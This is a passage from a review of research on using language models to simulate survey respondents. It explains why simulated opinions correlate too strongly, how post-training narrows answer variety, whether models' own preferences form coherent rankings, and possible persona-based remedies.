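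A simulation meant only to substitute for survey data also needs to reproduce the noise in real surveys, because noise weakens the correlations they find. A researcher who planned a survey using a noiseless simulation would expect stronger links than the survey would show, and might recruit too few people to detect the weaker ones.

### Studies that find weak or misplaced links

Most of the earlier results that seem to conflict with over-constraint come from studies that measured something else. Williams and colleagues correlated group averages. Among real people, these averages typically correlate at about 0.78, and since a correlation cannot exceed 1, a model's correlations could be at most 1.28 times as strong. Their test could show that a model linked the wrong views, but it could hardly show that the links were too strong.

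Libovický's correlations came from repeated runs without personas, so they don't concern simulated people. In Argyle and colleagues' test, GPT-3 never supplied both answers in a pair, so the slightly weak associations they found don't show how strongly two simulated answers are linked.

A good pattern score, like that of the best language model in Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's study, doesn't rule out over-constraint either. In Liu and colleagues' data, Gemini's pattern was nearly perfect, but its links between views were too strong.

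The links can be too weak if the personas contain little political information. Bang and colleagues also tried personas consisting only of a model-written life story, chosen to fit a respondent's demographics and politics but without stating their party or ideology outright. After the researchers matched each question's marginal distribution, the simulated opinions on different subjects were only 0.16 to 0.68 times as strongly correlated as real people's. The same models linked opinions too strongly when the prompt stated a party and an ideology, so the strength of the links depends on the personas as well as the model.

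## Why do simulated people follow their profiles so closely?

The leading explanation is that a language model asked to play one person gives the average answer of everyone with that person's profile (the conditional mean). Real people who share a profile vary widely around that average. When a simulation loses this variation, the profile becomes almost the only thing that makes simulated people's answers differ.

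Suppose one trait, such as how traditional someone is, explains 20% of the variation in the answers to two questions, and everything else that affects the two answers is unrelated. The answers then have a correlation of 0.2. If every simulated person gave the conditional mean, the trait would explain all the variation in both answers and the correlation would be 1. In between, the correlation depends on *k*, the share of the individual variation that the simulation keeps:

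correlation = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8*k*)

| Individual variation kept | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 25% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.71 |
| None | 1 |

Real profiles contain several traits, so the conditional means of two opinions don't have to correlate perfectly. For example, views on taxes might depend mostly on income, and views on school prayer mostly on religion. But if nothing outside the profile links two opinions, their conditional means always correlate more strongly than people's actual answers do.

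Correlations between answers rise when individual variation shrinks more than the variation that comes from the profile. Shrinking every difference between people by the same proportion leaves correlations unchanged, so reduced variation alone can't explain the inflated correlations in the answers of Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's simulated employees, though they partly blame it. Their observation that the models applied a persona's general outlook to questions that real employees treated as separate subjects fits better.

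### A test with 14,000 matched respondents

Suchecki and Florès could test this explanation because they had matched each simulated respondent to a real participant in the European Social Survey. They used regression to predict the answers to the 15 questions from the 31 details in each persona. In the table, the total variance of people's answers is scaled to 1.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
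|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Remaining variance | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total variance | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

Both models lost most of the individual variation, as the conditional-mean account predicts, but they also exaggerated the differences between profiles. A simulation that gave exact conditional means would have had 0.192 in the first row and zero in the second.

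For Gemini, the two errors matter about equally. With only the loss of individual variation, the persona would explain 0.192 / (0.192 + 0.255), or 43%, of the variation in its answers. With only the exaggerated differences between profiles, it would explain 0.617 / (0.617 + 0.808), also 43%. With both errors, it explains about 70%. For GPT-5-mini, the loss of individual variation alone would give 57% and the exaggeration alone 37%.

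The exaggeration was especially large on whether children should learn obedience and respect for authority. Differences between profiles explained 0.228 of the variance in real people's answers. In each model's simulation, those differences produced 1.22 times the total variance found among real people.

Suchecki and Florès also estimated the typical answer for each profile (the conditional mean), using a regression fitted to other participants' answers. Gemini's answers correlated with these estimates at 0.59 and GPT-5-mini's at 0.55, both higher than the 0.44 for people's own answers. The models were much worse at matching the particular person behind each persona, with correlations of 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.44 for the regression, which used the same details.

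A correlation of 0.59 is still far from 1, and the models' average answer to a question was off by about half a standard deviation. For example, 80% of Gemini's simulated respondents and 89% of GPT-5-mini's were "quite interested" in politics, compared with 33% of real people. Because of such errors, the models' answers were on average about as far from the conditional mean as people's answers were. They were clearly closer only after the researchers removed each question's average error, and even then not for the questions about obedience and loyalty to leaders. The models seem to give the answers they have learned to associate with a profile, and these can have the wrong average and differ too much or too little between profiles.

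Asking a model the same question again doesn't restore the missing variation between individuals. When Suchecki and Florès repeated their questions to GPT-5-mini, two answers from the same persona were identical 70% of the time. The variance between runs was 0.098, only 12% of the 0.808 variance among real people that the persona doesn't explain. It is also the wrong kind of variation, because it changes from run to run, whereas a real person with an unusual opinion usually still holds it a week later. The researchers set Gemini to give its most likely answer every time, which may account for some of its missing variation. That can't explain the result for GPT-5-mini, which chose its words partly at random and still varied less than Gemini.

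In *Personas Are Not People*, Harry and Feng (2026) argue that longer profiles won't solve the problem either. People behave differently as employees, parents or friends, but a fixed persona gives the model the same information about a person in every situation. Under two assumptions, Harry and Feng prove that a simulation built this way can't reproduce how a particular person responds to a particular situation, however detailed the persona. The proof is less relevant to a single questionnaire, where the situation hardly changes. Their own tests couldn't confirm it, because they found almost no person-specific signal in any system, including their proposed alternative.

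### Which details the models use

Suchecki and Florès divided the variation that the persona explains among the details in it. The table shows how much each kind of detail contributed.

| | People | Gemini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 32% | 14% | 9% |
| Circumstances, such as age and education | 31% | 33% | 21% |
| Personal values | 37% | 53% | 70% |

The models relied heavily on whichever value was closest in meaning to the question. Caring for nature contributed 25% of the explained variation in how responsible people felt for reducing climate change, compared with 54% for Gemini and 62% for GPT-5-mini. For support for reducing income differences, belief in equal treatment contributed 14% among people, 48% for Gemini and 67% for GPT-5-mini. The country people lived in explained more of the variation in their views on income differences than this belief did.

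The models used some of the same values repeatedly, though they didn't use fewer details than one needs to predict people's answers. For eight of the 15 questions, on subjects from trust to climate change, one of the three details that most influenced GPT-5-mini's answers was how much the persona cared about understanding different people. Answers that depend on the same value rise and fall together, and Suchecki and Florès suggest that this is one reason the simulated answers have only about five effective dimensions, compared with nearly ten for people's.

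To test whether these details drive the answers, they then withheld the three most influential details for each question from 1,000 GPT-5-mini personas, either by deleting them or by marking them "not recorded".

| | All details | Three deleted | Three marked "not recorded" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the details shown | 0.427 | 0.230 | 0.219 |
| Remaining variance | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.201 |
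| Total variance | 0.613 | 0.428 | 0.420 |

Withholding the details removed about half of the explained variance. The two methods gave similar results, so the shorter prompt wasn't the main reason for the drop.

Real people differ from each other just as much when a researcher knows less about them. Removing details from their profiles therefore leaves the total variance in their answers unchanged, and the variation those details explained becomes unexplained. A model that answered as a random person matching each profile would show the same pattern. When details were removed from GPT-5-mini's profiles, most of the variation they had explained disappeared, and the share of personas giving the most common answer rose from 45% to 55%.

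GPT-5-mini also relied more on the remaining details. These 28 details explained 18.4% of the variance when the persona was complete and 23.0% after the deletion. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers removed only the most influential detail, and the second most influential took its place for 13 of the 15 questions.

These experiments show that the details in a persona cause much of the variation in its answers, but they don't explain how a model comes to work this way. Researchers have changed models' training, the wording of personas and how they ask the questions, but most measured how much individual answers vary, not how strongly different answers correlate. Claims that one of these factors causes over-constraint are therefore usually inferences.

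### Guessing and sampling reward different answers

*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) suggests that models give typical answers because training rewards correct guesses. Suppose 60% of a group supports a policy. A model that says yes 60% of the time will match a randomly chosen member in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, of cases. A model that always says yes will match in 60%. However many opinions there are, a model gets the most matches on average by always giving the most common one.

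Li and colleagues proposed this hypothesis to explain why GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 under-represented minority opinions on abortion and immigration. They didn't test it by changing how a model is trained.

Their proof also doesn't describe pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict the next word in ordinary text. The score at this stage is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. In the example, a model that gives yes a probability of 60% has an average score of −0.67, while one that gives it 99% scores −1.85. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for learning the real split of opinion. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) argues that the same scoring rule pushes a model toward the average answer, but that happens only when a model must make a single guess and can't spread its probability over several answers.

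Single guesses reduce variation whatever kind of program makes them. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), language models kept 84% to 85% of the variation in people's answers, while a random forest kept 72%.

A model can also describe how opinion is divided and still fail to reproduce the division. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked the same GPT-4o personas the same questions 50 times. In 57% of persona-question pairs, the answer never changed. When the researchers instead asked GPT-4o in a single prompt to estimate how the public would answer, its error was less than half that of the combined persona answers (0.22 compared with 0.46, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible).

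### The effect of post-training

Post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained base model into an assistant, makes models' answers less varied. The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Jang and colleagues varied the amount of post-training. They calculated how post-training had changed the numbers inside a model and added between 0% and 125% of that change to the base model. They then asked each version to pick options with stated probabilities, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%. The table shows how far the picks were from the requested probabilities, on the same 0-to-1 scale.

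| Share of the change added | Qwen2.5 | OLMo-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.198 | 0.236 |
| 100% | 0.459 | 0.317 |
| 125% | 0.519 | 0.410 |

For OLMo-2, an open model, the change covered only the first stage of post-training, and two later stages increased the error further. Additional training that didn't teach the model to follow instructions had no such effect. A version of Qwen2.5 trained this way on trillions of extra words and symbols did about as well as the base model. So post-training increased the error in these models, at least on artificial tasks, though the base models weren't reliable either.

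Ziaei found a similar loss of variety in opinions, using people's answers to six World Values Survey questions in 12 countries. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B gave answers with 1.22 times the human standard deviation. The first stage of post-training, which produced a model called Tulu 3, lowered this ratio to 0.59, and later stages barely changed it. Accuracy rose by less than one percentage point.

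Some of the base model's extra variation was probably error, however. It predicted 50.3% of people's answers correctly, while always choosing each question's most common answer would have been correct 52.6% of the time. The base model also needed a different prompt format, so post-training wasn't the only difference between the two versions.

Post-training may also explain the exaggerated differences between profiles. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 questions about the economy. The models answered as members of six groups, such as Democrats, Protestants and people with high incomes. Differences between the groups were about 70% of their real size in the base models' answers and about twice their real size in the post-trained models'.

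Doubling the differences between groups could make correlations much stronger. Variance depends on squared differences, so doubling them would quadruple the variance that a trait explains. A trait that explains 20% of the variation among people would then explain 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.8), or 50%, of the variation in the simulation, even if the simulation kept all the individual variation.

Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model is in effect an assistant character playing another person, and that this extra layer limits the variety of its answers. They haven't tested this, and they mention the simpler possibility that post-training makes answers less random. Less randomness alone can exaggerate group differences. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy. If every simulated person gives their group's most common answer, the gap grows from 20 percentage points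 to 100.

Bang and colleagues' experiment with Qwen supports the simpler explanation. They made its personas more consistent without changing the model itself and, unlike the post-training studies, measured correlations between answers. Simulated members of each party converged on one typical set of answers, and the mismatch with the human correlations was 2.24 to 2.54, compared with 1.10 between two samples of real people.

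### The effect of training on survey answers

Fine-tuning a model on real survey answers can make its guesses more accurate while further reducing their variety. Ziaei trained a post-trained version of Tulu 3 on 100,000 answers from the World Values Survey and tested it on different questions. Its accuracy rose from 49.7% to 57.9%, but the standard deviation of its answers fell from 0.64 to 0.50 times that of human answers.

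The loss varied widely by country. The fine-tuned model kept 87% of the human standard deviation for Britain and 73% for the United States, but 16% for Ethiopia and 11% for Nigeria. Most of this gap existed before fine-tuning.

| Version of the model | Five Western countries | Seven other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After the first stage of post-training | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After fine-tuning on survey answers | 0.76 | 0.33 |

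The gap isn't inevitable, since a smaller Qwen model had almost none at any stage.

The conditional-mean account can't fully explain the results for Nigeria and Ethiopia. Ziaei estimates that an ideal guesser with the same personas would keep about 31% of the human standard deviation on average, so the model seems to have ignored differences that were visible in the personas. One question asked how justifiable it is for a man to beat his wife, from 1 (never) to 10. The fine-tuned model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents, although the average answer in Kenya was 3.44. GPT-4o's answers to this question didn't vary either, even without this fine-tuning, so post-training may have taught both models the socially acceptable answer.

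Models may produce more variety on issues they have learned are contested. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), simulated samples kept on average less than a quarter of the standard deviation found in the World Values Survey. But they kept about two-thirds of the variation on homosexuality in Singapore, a well-known subject of moral disagreement there.

Ziaei also ran what amounts to a test of Li and colleagues' hypothesis, giving the Qwen model a higher reward the more common its answer was among people in the same country. The average reward is then the same sum of *p* × *q* as in their proof, and it is highest when the model always gives the most common answer. The standard deviation of Qwen's answers fell from 0.73 to 0.21 times that of human answers. Rewarding Qwen instead for matching individual people's answers hardly changed anything, possibly because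 people with the same profile disagree so often that the reward gave it no clear direction.

### Stereotyped portrayals of groups

A model that relies on a stereotype will give members of a group similar answers and exaggerate how they differ from everyone else. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, were among the first to measure this. They called a simulation a caricature if its text was easy to tell apart from text written without a persona and focused more on the persona's identity than on the subject. For example, when GPT-4 wrote about computers and electronics as a nonbinary person, it concentrated on identity-related issues. Its simulations of political groups and marginalized racial groups were especially likely to be caricatures.

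Part of the reason may be that text about a group often comes from people outside it. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four models with 3,200 people, some answering as themselves and some imitating members of other groups. When asked what life is like for a person with impaired vision, the models gave answers closer to outsiders' imitations than to the group's own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons. In an answer about immigration, one simulated person with impaired vision began by regretting that they couldn't "visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border".

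Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, since names are more likely than labels to appear alongside text written by the person they refer to. The models' answers often moved closer to those of real group members but still differed from them. The models tested date from 2023, but newer ones have similar problems. In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 overemphasized race in the 1,512 personas they wrote.

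Stereotypes would strengthen the links between opinions if they covered several opinions at once, as political stereotypes usually do. But these studies examined written descriptions and answers to separate questions, so we can only infer a connection to over-constraint. Shi and Haupt provide more direct evidence, since their simulated philosophers held positions that followed their specialisms too closely.

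In the European data, national stereotypes can't explain much of why simulated people follow their profiles so closely. Country explained 6.0% of the variance in people's answers, 8.7% in Gemini's and 3.7% in GPT-5-mini's. Personal values explained more than four times as much variance in the models' answers as in people's.

### Answering many questions at once

Over-constraint doesn't require a model to answer a whole questionnaire in one conversation, since Suchecki and Florès found it when they asked every question separately. Asking the questions together or separately made no difference for Gemini in Liu and colleagues' study, but it might for GPT-6.1-Sol, which Bang and colleagues tested only with all the questions together.

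## Do a model's own answers form a coherent set of values?

When nobody gives a language model a persona, its choices between pairs of outcomes usually fit a single ranking fairly well. But changing the format of the questions can change the ranking, and a consistent ranking doesn't have to resemble the priorities of any group of people. Studies seem to disagree about whether models have coherent values partly because "coherent" can refer to any of these three properties.

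| Property | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | The same answer when the wording or format changes | Supporting a carbon tax only when "agree" is the first option |
| Consistency | No contradictions between answers to different questions | Ranking liberty above loyalty, loyalty above fairness, and fairness above liberty |
| Human-like pattern | Priorities that go together as people's do | Valuing tradition more whenever it values novelty more |

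A model that gave the circular ranking in the table every time would be stable but inconsistent. A model that always ranked stamp collecting above every other goal would be stable and consistent, but not human-like.

### One model is one respondent

A model without a persona is like a single respondent, so researchers have to create variation in its answers before they can calculate correlations. Libovický did this by running the same model repeatedly. Others change the prompt. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), for example, put each question in 625 different contexts.

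*Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) tested six models with several kinds of prompt. With each kind, the models completed a 57-question survey 300 times, answering all the questions in one session each time. The survey measures 19 values, a finer division of Schwartz's ten. For each set of answers, the researchers drew a map that placed strongly correlated values close together, and compared it with a map based on 53,472 people. The table shows the mismatch for three of the models at the lowest temperature, where 0 is a perfect match.

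| What the prompt adds | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| A name | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Age, gender, job and hobby | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| One value to emphasize | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Without a persona, the models tended either to give nearly the same answers in every run or to answer questions about the same value inconsistently. The best match came from telling a model to answer as someone who, for example, obeys all rules and laws. The models then rated that value and its neighbors on Schwartz's circle high and values on the opposite side low, with ratings roughly following a sine curve around the circle.

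Such a curve is enough to produce the human arrangement. If the ratings followed it exactly and the emphasized values were evenly spaced, the correlation between any two values would equal the cosine of the angle between them. Neighboring values would correlate at almost 1 and opposite values at −1. The map would be a perfect circle, but the correlations would be much stronger than people's. The close match is therefore good evidence that models know how human values are arranged, but we can learn little from it about the answers they give as themselves.

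Researchers can also compare different models. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) reports correlations between Schwartz's values and new value scales built from models' answers. Models that scored higher on risk-taking also valued self-direction (0.60) and stimulation (0.58) more, and security (−0.78) and tradition (−0.57) less. The correlation between risk-taking and benevolence was close to zero. Schwartz's theory arranges human values in a circle and predicts roughly this rise and fall in correlations around it. But a scale for rationality had no close equivalent among Schwartz's values, so the pattern was only partly human-like.

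### Stable answers without a party line

In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) tested whether models' political answers are stable before asking whether they fit together. They used 239 statements from questionnaires that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. They paraphrased each statement, negated it, replaced it with its opposite and swapped the order of the answer options, and they sampled 30 answers to each prompt. The table shows how well answers to the original and altered statements agreed. A perfectly stable respondent would score close to 1 for paraphrases and −1 for negations and opposites.

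| | Paraphrase | Negation | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | −0.11 | −0.17 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 |
| Six students | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 |

The largest model handled paraphrases as well as the students did, but it often agreed with both a statement and its negation. People do this too, though less often.

Ceron and colleagues then kept only the statements on which a model passed every test. On these, the larger models favored environmental protection, a bigger welfare state and a liberal society, which are typically left-wing positions. But they also favored law and order, and took no clear side on migration. The researchers concluded that the models have political biases but no consistent worldview.

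Most people would also fail this test. Their opinions on different issues are only weakly linked, so it is not unusual to want both generous welfare and tough policing. The models' answers are less consistent than a party program, but that doesn't make them contradictory or unlike a voter's.

The evidence against stability is more serious. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A study that used only one format could therefore match a model to the wrong country.

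Khan and colleagues also tested whether a few cultural dimensions are enough to predict how countries group together on all six. The predictions were close to chance both for models answering as people from different countries and for the real countries, so this result doesn't show that models are less coherent than people.

### Fitting a utility function

*Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), provides the best-known evidence for coherence. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked which the model would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". They asked each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders.

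If a set of preferences contains no cycles, a researcher can give every outcome a number, called its utility, so that the preferred outcome always has the higher number. Models don't always make the same choice, so Mazeika and colleagues treated each utility as a bell curve with an average μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing outcome *x* over outcome *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ*x*² + σ*y*²))

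where Φ converts the gap between the utilities into a probability. A computer searches for the averages and variances that best fit the observed choices. It then selects more pairs to ask about, mostly those with similar utilities that it has rarely compared, and repeats the process.

Suppose the average utilities are 1.5 for less poverty, 0.5 for a kayak and 0 for a government shutdown, and every variance is 0.5, so the square root is 1.

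| Choice | Gap in utility | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Less poverty over a kayak | 1 | 84% |
| A kayak over a shutdown | 0.5 | 69% |
| Less poverty over a shutdown | 1.5 | 93% |

The first two gaps determine the last one, so a researcher can hold back some comparisons and check whether the fitted utilities predict them. A good fit isn't guaranteed, because the utility function has only about 1,000 adjustable numbers to account for preferences across the 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes.

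The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, less than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle. If the choices were random, 25% would, because two of the eight possible combinations of choices are cycles.

The basic result also holds for newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that, for seven models including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-back choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and subject. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks, such as which of two questions to answer, and then carry out the one they chose. More capable models again had fewer cycles, though the trend was weaker without the models that strongly favored one answer position.

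To check whether the models' utilities were stable, Mazeika and colleagues also translated the questions into six other languages, changed the punctuation and option labels, and placed the questions after long passages of software code. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini remained highly correlated across these versions. This is consistent with Khan and colleagues' findings, because a ranking based on thousands of choices can stay similar even when many individual answers change. But all of these versions forced the model to choose one of two outcomes.

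### What a good fit leaves open

A model can score well on these tests with only a coarse ranking. Suppose it sorts outcomes into ten equal groups, from terrible to wonderful, and chooses at random between outcomes in the same group. About 90% of pairs come from different groups, so the utilities can predict those choices perfectly. They predict the other 10% correctly half the time, for a total accuracy of 95%. A cycle can occur only among three outcomes in the same group. These make up 1% of all sets of three, and a quarter of them form a cycle, so the cycle rate is 0.25%. These results are about as good as those of real models.

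Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested finer distinctions. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and created seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. When a model compared two versions of the same outcome directly, it chose the better one 97% of the time. They then compared all seven versions with each of 30 other outcomes. A better version should never win less often than a worse one, but on average this held for only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences. A model might therefore prefer an improved outcome to the original, and the original to some alternative, yet prefer the alternative to the improved outcome.

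This measure exaggerates the problem, because one small dip anywhere in a sequence counts as a failure. If dips were independent and equally likely at each of the six steps, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that only about 8% of steps went the wrong way. A model that was insensitive to the changes and made the same choice for every version would also pass. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but the smallest share of sequences with a statistically reliable trend, 58%. The study shows that fitted rankings are unreliable in their details, but not that models lack broad preferences.

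Ajayi and colleagues also dispute the claim that coherence grows with scale. The table shows the share of sequences that passed for three sizes of GPT-5.4.

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models, but the largest did worse than the middle one. This is only weak evidence against the trend Mazeika and colleagues found, because they tested a much wider range of models. Ajayi and colleagues also point out that developers may have trained the smaller GPT-5.4 models on the largest one's outputs.

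A good fit also doesn't show that utilities drive behavior outside the test. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to use models' preferences to motivate better work and found no reliable effect, according to Wang, Lobanova and colleagues.

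### Forced choices and averages

The sharpest dispute is about forced choices. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o about the same countries using two rating scales. It favored some countries over others when the scale had four options and no neutral one, but when they added "No preference" as a fifth option, it chose that in every comparison.

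Forcing a model to choose doesn't necessarily create a preference. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models express indifference by always picking the same letter. GPT-4o picked "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever option was listed first. But it consistently chose the money when they raised the amount to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Averaging over both orders counts same-letter answers as a 50–50 split, and this made the utilities fit better across many models.

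GPT-4o's unequal choices between countries therefore probably reflect a real tendency. But the tendency disappeared when the model could treat everyone equally, so it is a poor guide to what GPT-4o would do when equal treatment is an option. The neutral answers aren't necessarily a better guide to every situation, since training may have taught the model that neutrality is the acceptable answer.

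Averaging can also make a model look more stable than it is. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty and physical care. The models judged six sets of violations, each in both orders, without reasoning first.

In 60% of the 60 resulting cases, a model's majority choices fitted a single ranking, whereas random choices between seven items would do so only 0.24% of the time (7! / 2²¹). But the models followed their ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair in only 13% of cases.

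Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the contradictions in it, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Some of these changes were trivial, such as two neighboring principles trading places, but one of Grok's rankings almost completely reversed. When Wasson and colleagues averaged the results, four of the five models produced a neat ranking with physical care first and loyalty last, as most people do. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the individual ones. An average describes a model's overall tendency, but a user sees the answer to only one version of a question.

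### Coherent but unlike any population

Consistency only rules out contradictions. Seven principles can be ranked in 5,040 ways, all of them consistent, but people hold some of these rankings far more often than others. GPT-4o's utility for its own wellbeing was higher than its utility for that of a middle-class American. This is consistent, but one wouldn't expect to find that priority in a human population.

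A model can also share the most common human ranking and lack the others. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) studied dilemmas in which a runaway car must hit one of two people, and estimated how many separate rankings of whom to spare were needed to explain the choices. The choices of Google's Gemma 4 31B needed one, which protected children and pregnant women. People's choices needed three. The most common, accounting for 59% of comparisons, resembled Gemma's. Another 26% came from a ranking that favored doctors and executives over children and pregnant women. A thousand runs of Gemma would therefore be highly consistent but would contain almost none of the disagreement that produces correlations among people.

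Other models did seem to combine several rankings, which can create contradictions even if each ranking is consistent. Suppose a model uses the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often. It will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. But several rankings don't necessarily represent several human viewpoints. Neither of the two main rankings for Gemma 3 12B, an earlier model, matched either of the two main human ones. Explaining some models' answers about city populations also took several rankings, and there the differences reflect confusion about facts. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among 50 US cities in two of its rankings and 41st in the main one.

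Using many different models as respondents might not restore the missing disagreement. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more alike as models become more capable. In the study by Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, two models' preferences for types of question typically correlated at about 0.79. The remaining differences may depend more on how developers trained each model than on things like religion, income and upbringing, which help link people's opinions.

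A typical model can still resemble a typical person. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, reports that models tend to favor universalism, benevolence, conformity and security over power and achievement. In Rozen and colleagues' human data, people also rate benevolence highly and power low on average. But a model that always gives the average answers can't reproduce the correlations in Schwartz's circle, because those come from people who differ from the average, such as those who care unusually much about power and unusually little about the welfare of others.

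## Can simulated people be made to vary as real people do?

Giving each simulated person stable views of their own can bring the links between opinions closer to those found in real people, though no language model yet matches them fully. Making answers more random also weakens the links, but then the simulated people keep changing their answers.

### Why randomness is a false repair

Random answers weaken every correlation, so enough of them can make a simulated public look realistic even when its opinions are too tightly linked. In this invented example, the simulated opinions are linked twice as strongly as the real ones, but the simulated people answer more randomly.

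| | True correlation | Reliability of one answer | Correlation between single answers | Correlation between five-question averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Noisy simulation | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

Correlations between single answers are equally strong among real and simulated people. But averaging the answers to five questions on each subject removes much of the noise, and the simulated people's answers again correlate more strongly than real people's. A researcher who surveyed the same simulated people twice would also find many of them switching sides for no reason.

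Bang and colleagues found this problem when they tried the usual remedies on Qwen. They raised the temperature, reminded the model that "real people often hold mixed views", or added a backstory to each persona. They also adjusted the answers to match the human distribution within each party. The table gives results for the survey of online workers, where correlation error is the Frobenius distance between the human and simulated correlation matrices. The distance between two samples of real people was 1.10.

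| Remedy | Reliability relative to people | Correlation error | Correlation error when about as reliable as people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | 0.34 | 1.48 | 2.54 |
| Instruction to hold mixed views | 0.44 | 1.52 | 2.24 |
| First-person backstory | 0.33 | 1.51 | 2.51 |
| Life story written by the model | 0.43 | 1.46 | 2.29 |

When the personas were about as consistent as people, the error rose sharply, so the remedies had mostly masked the excess correlation with noise. Across all the remedies tested, Qwen's personas were 33% to 59% as reliable as people. Real respondents switched sides on an issue in 8.1% of cases when asked again ten days later, while two answers from the same persona were on opposite sides in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases.

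Before any adjustment, the instruction to hold mixed views also did little. It lowered the correlations between subjects by at most about 15%, and with every model and survey it made members of the same party more alike. On one question, whether an atheist should be allowed to teach, all of Gemma's personas gave the same answer.

Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* that a higher temperature can also distort average opinions. Suppose a persona chooses 1, 2 or 3 on a three-point scale with probabilities of 80%, 16% and 4%, for an average of 1.24. Doubling the temperature changes the probabilities to about 60%, 27% and 13% and moves the average to 1.54, closer to the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues developed a correction that widens the spread of each persona's possible answers without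 moving the average, but it doesn't give different personas different stable opinions.

More randomness doesn't produce the missing kinds of people either. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, varied the temperature from 0.1 to 1.5. This hardly changed how many real respondents lacked a close simulated match, but higher temperatures produced more simulated respondents who resembled no real person.

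### Giving each persona stable differences

Bang and colleagues designed an alternative, Latent-Predisposition Personas (LPP), which adds differences between people instead of noise. A program first draws each persona's political engagement at random, with a 25% chance of high, 35% of moderate and 40% of low. It then rates six values, such as tradition and security, as not very, somewhat or very important to the persona.

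Next, the program sets how the persona differs from its political side on each issue in the survey. It gives more of these differences to personas who pay little attention to politics, following Converse and Zaller. The table shows how often each kind occurs, as calculated from the method's settings.

| Engagement | About the same as their side | Somewhat different | Noticeably different |
|---|---|---|---|
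| High | Always | Never | Never |
| Moderate | 48% | 47% | 5% |
| Low | 19% | 34% | 47% |

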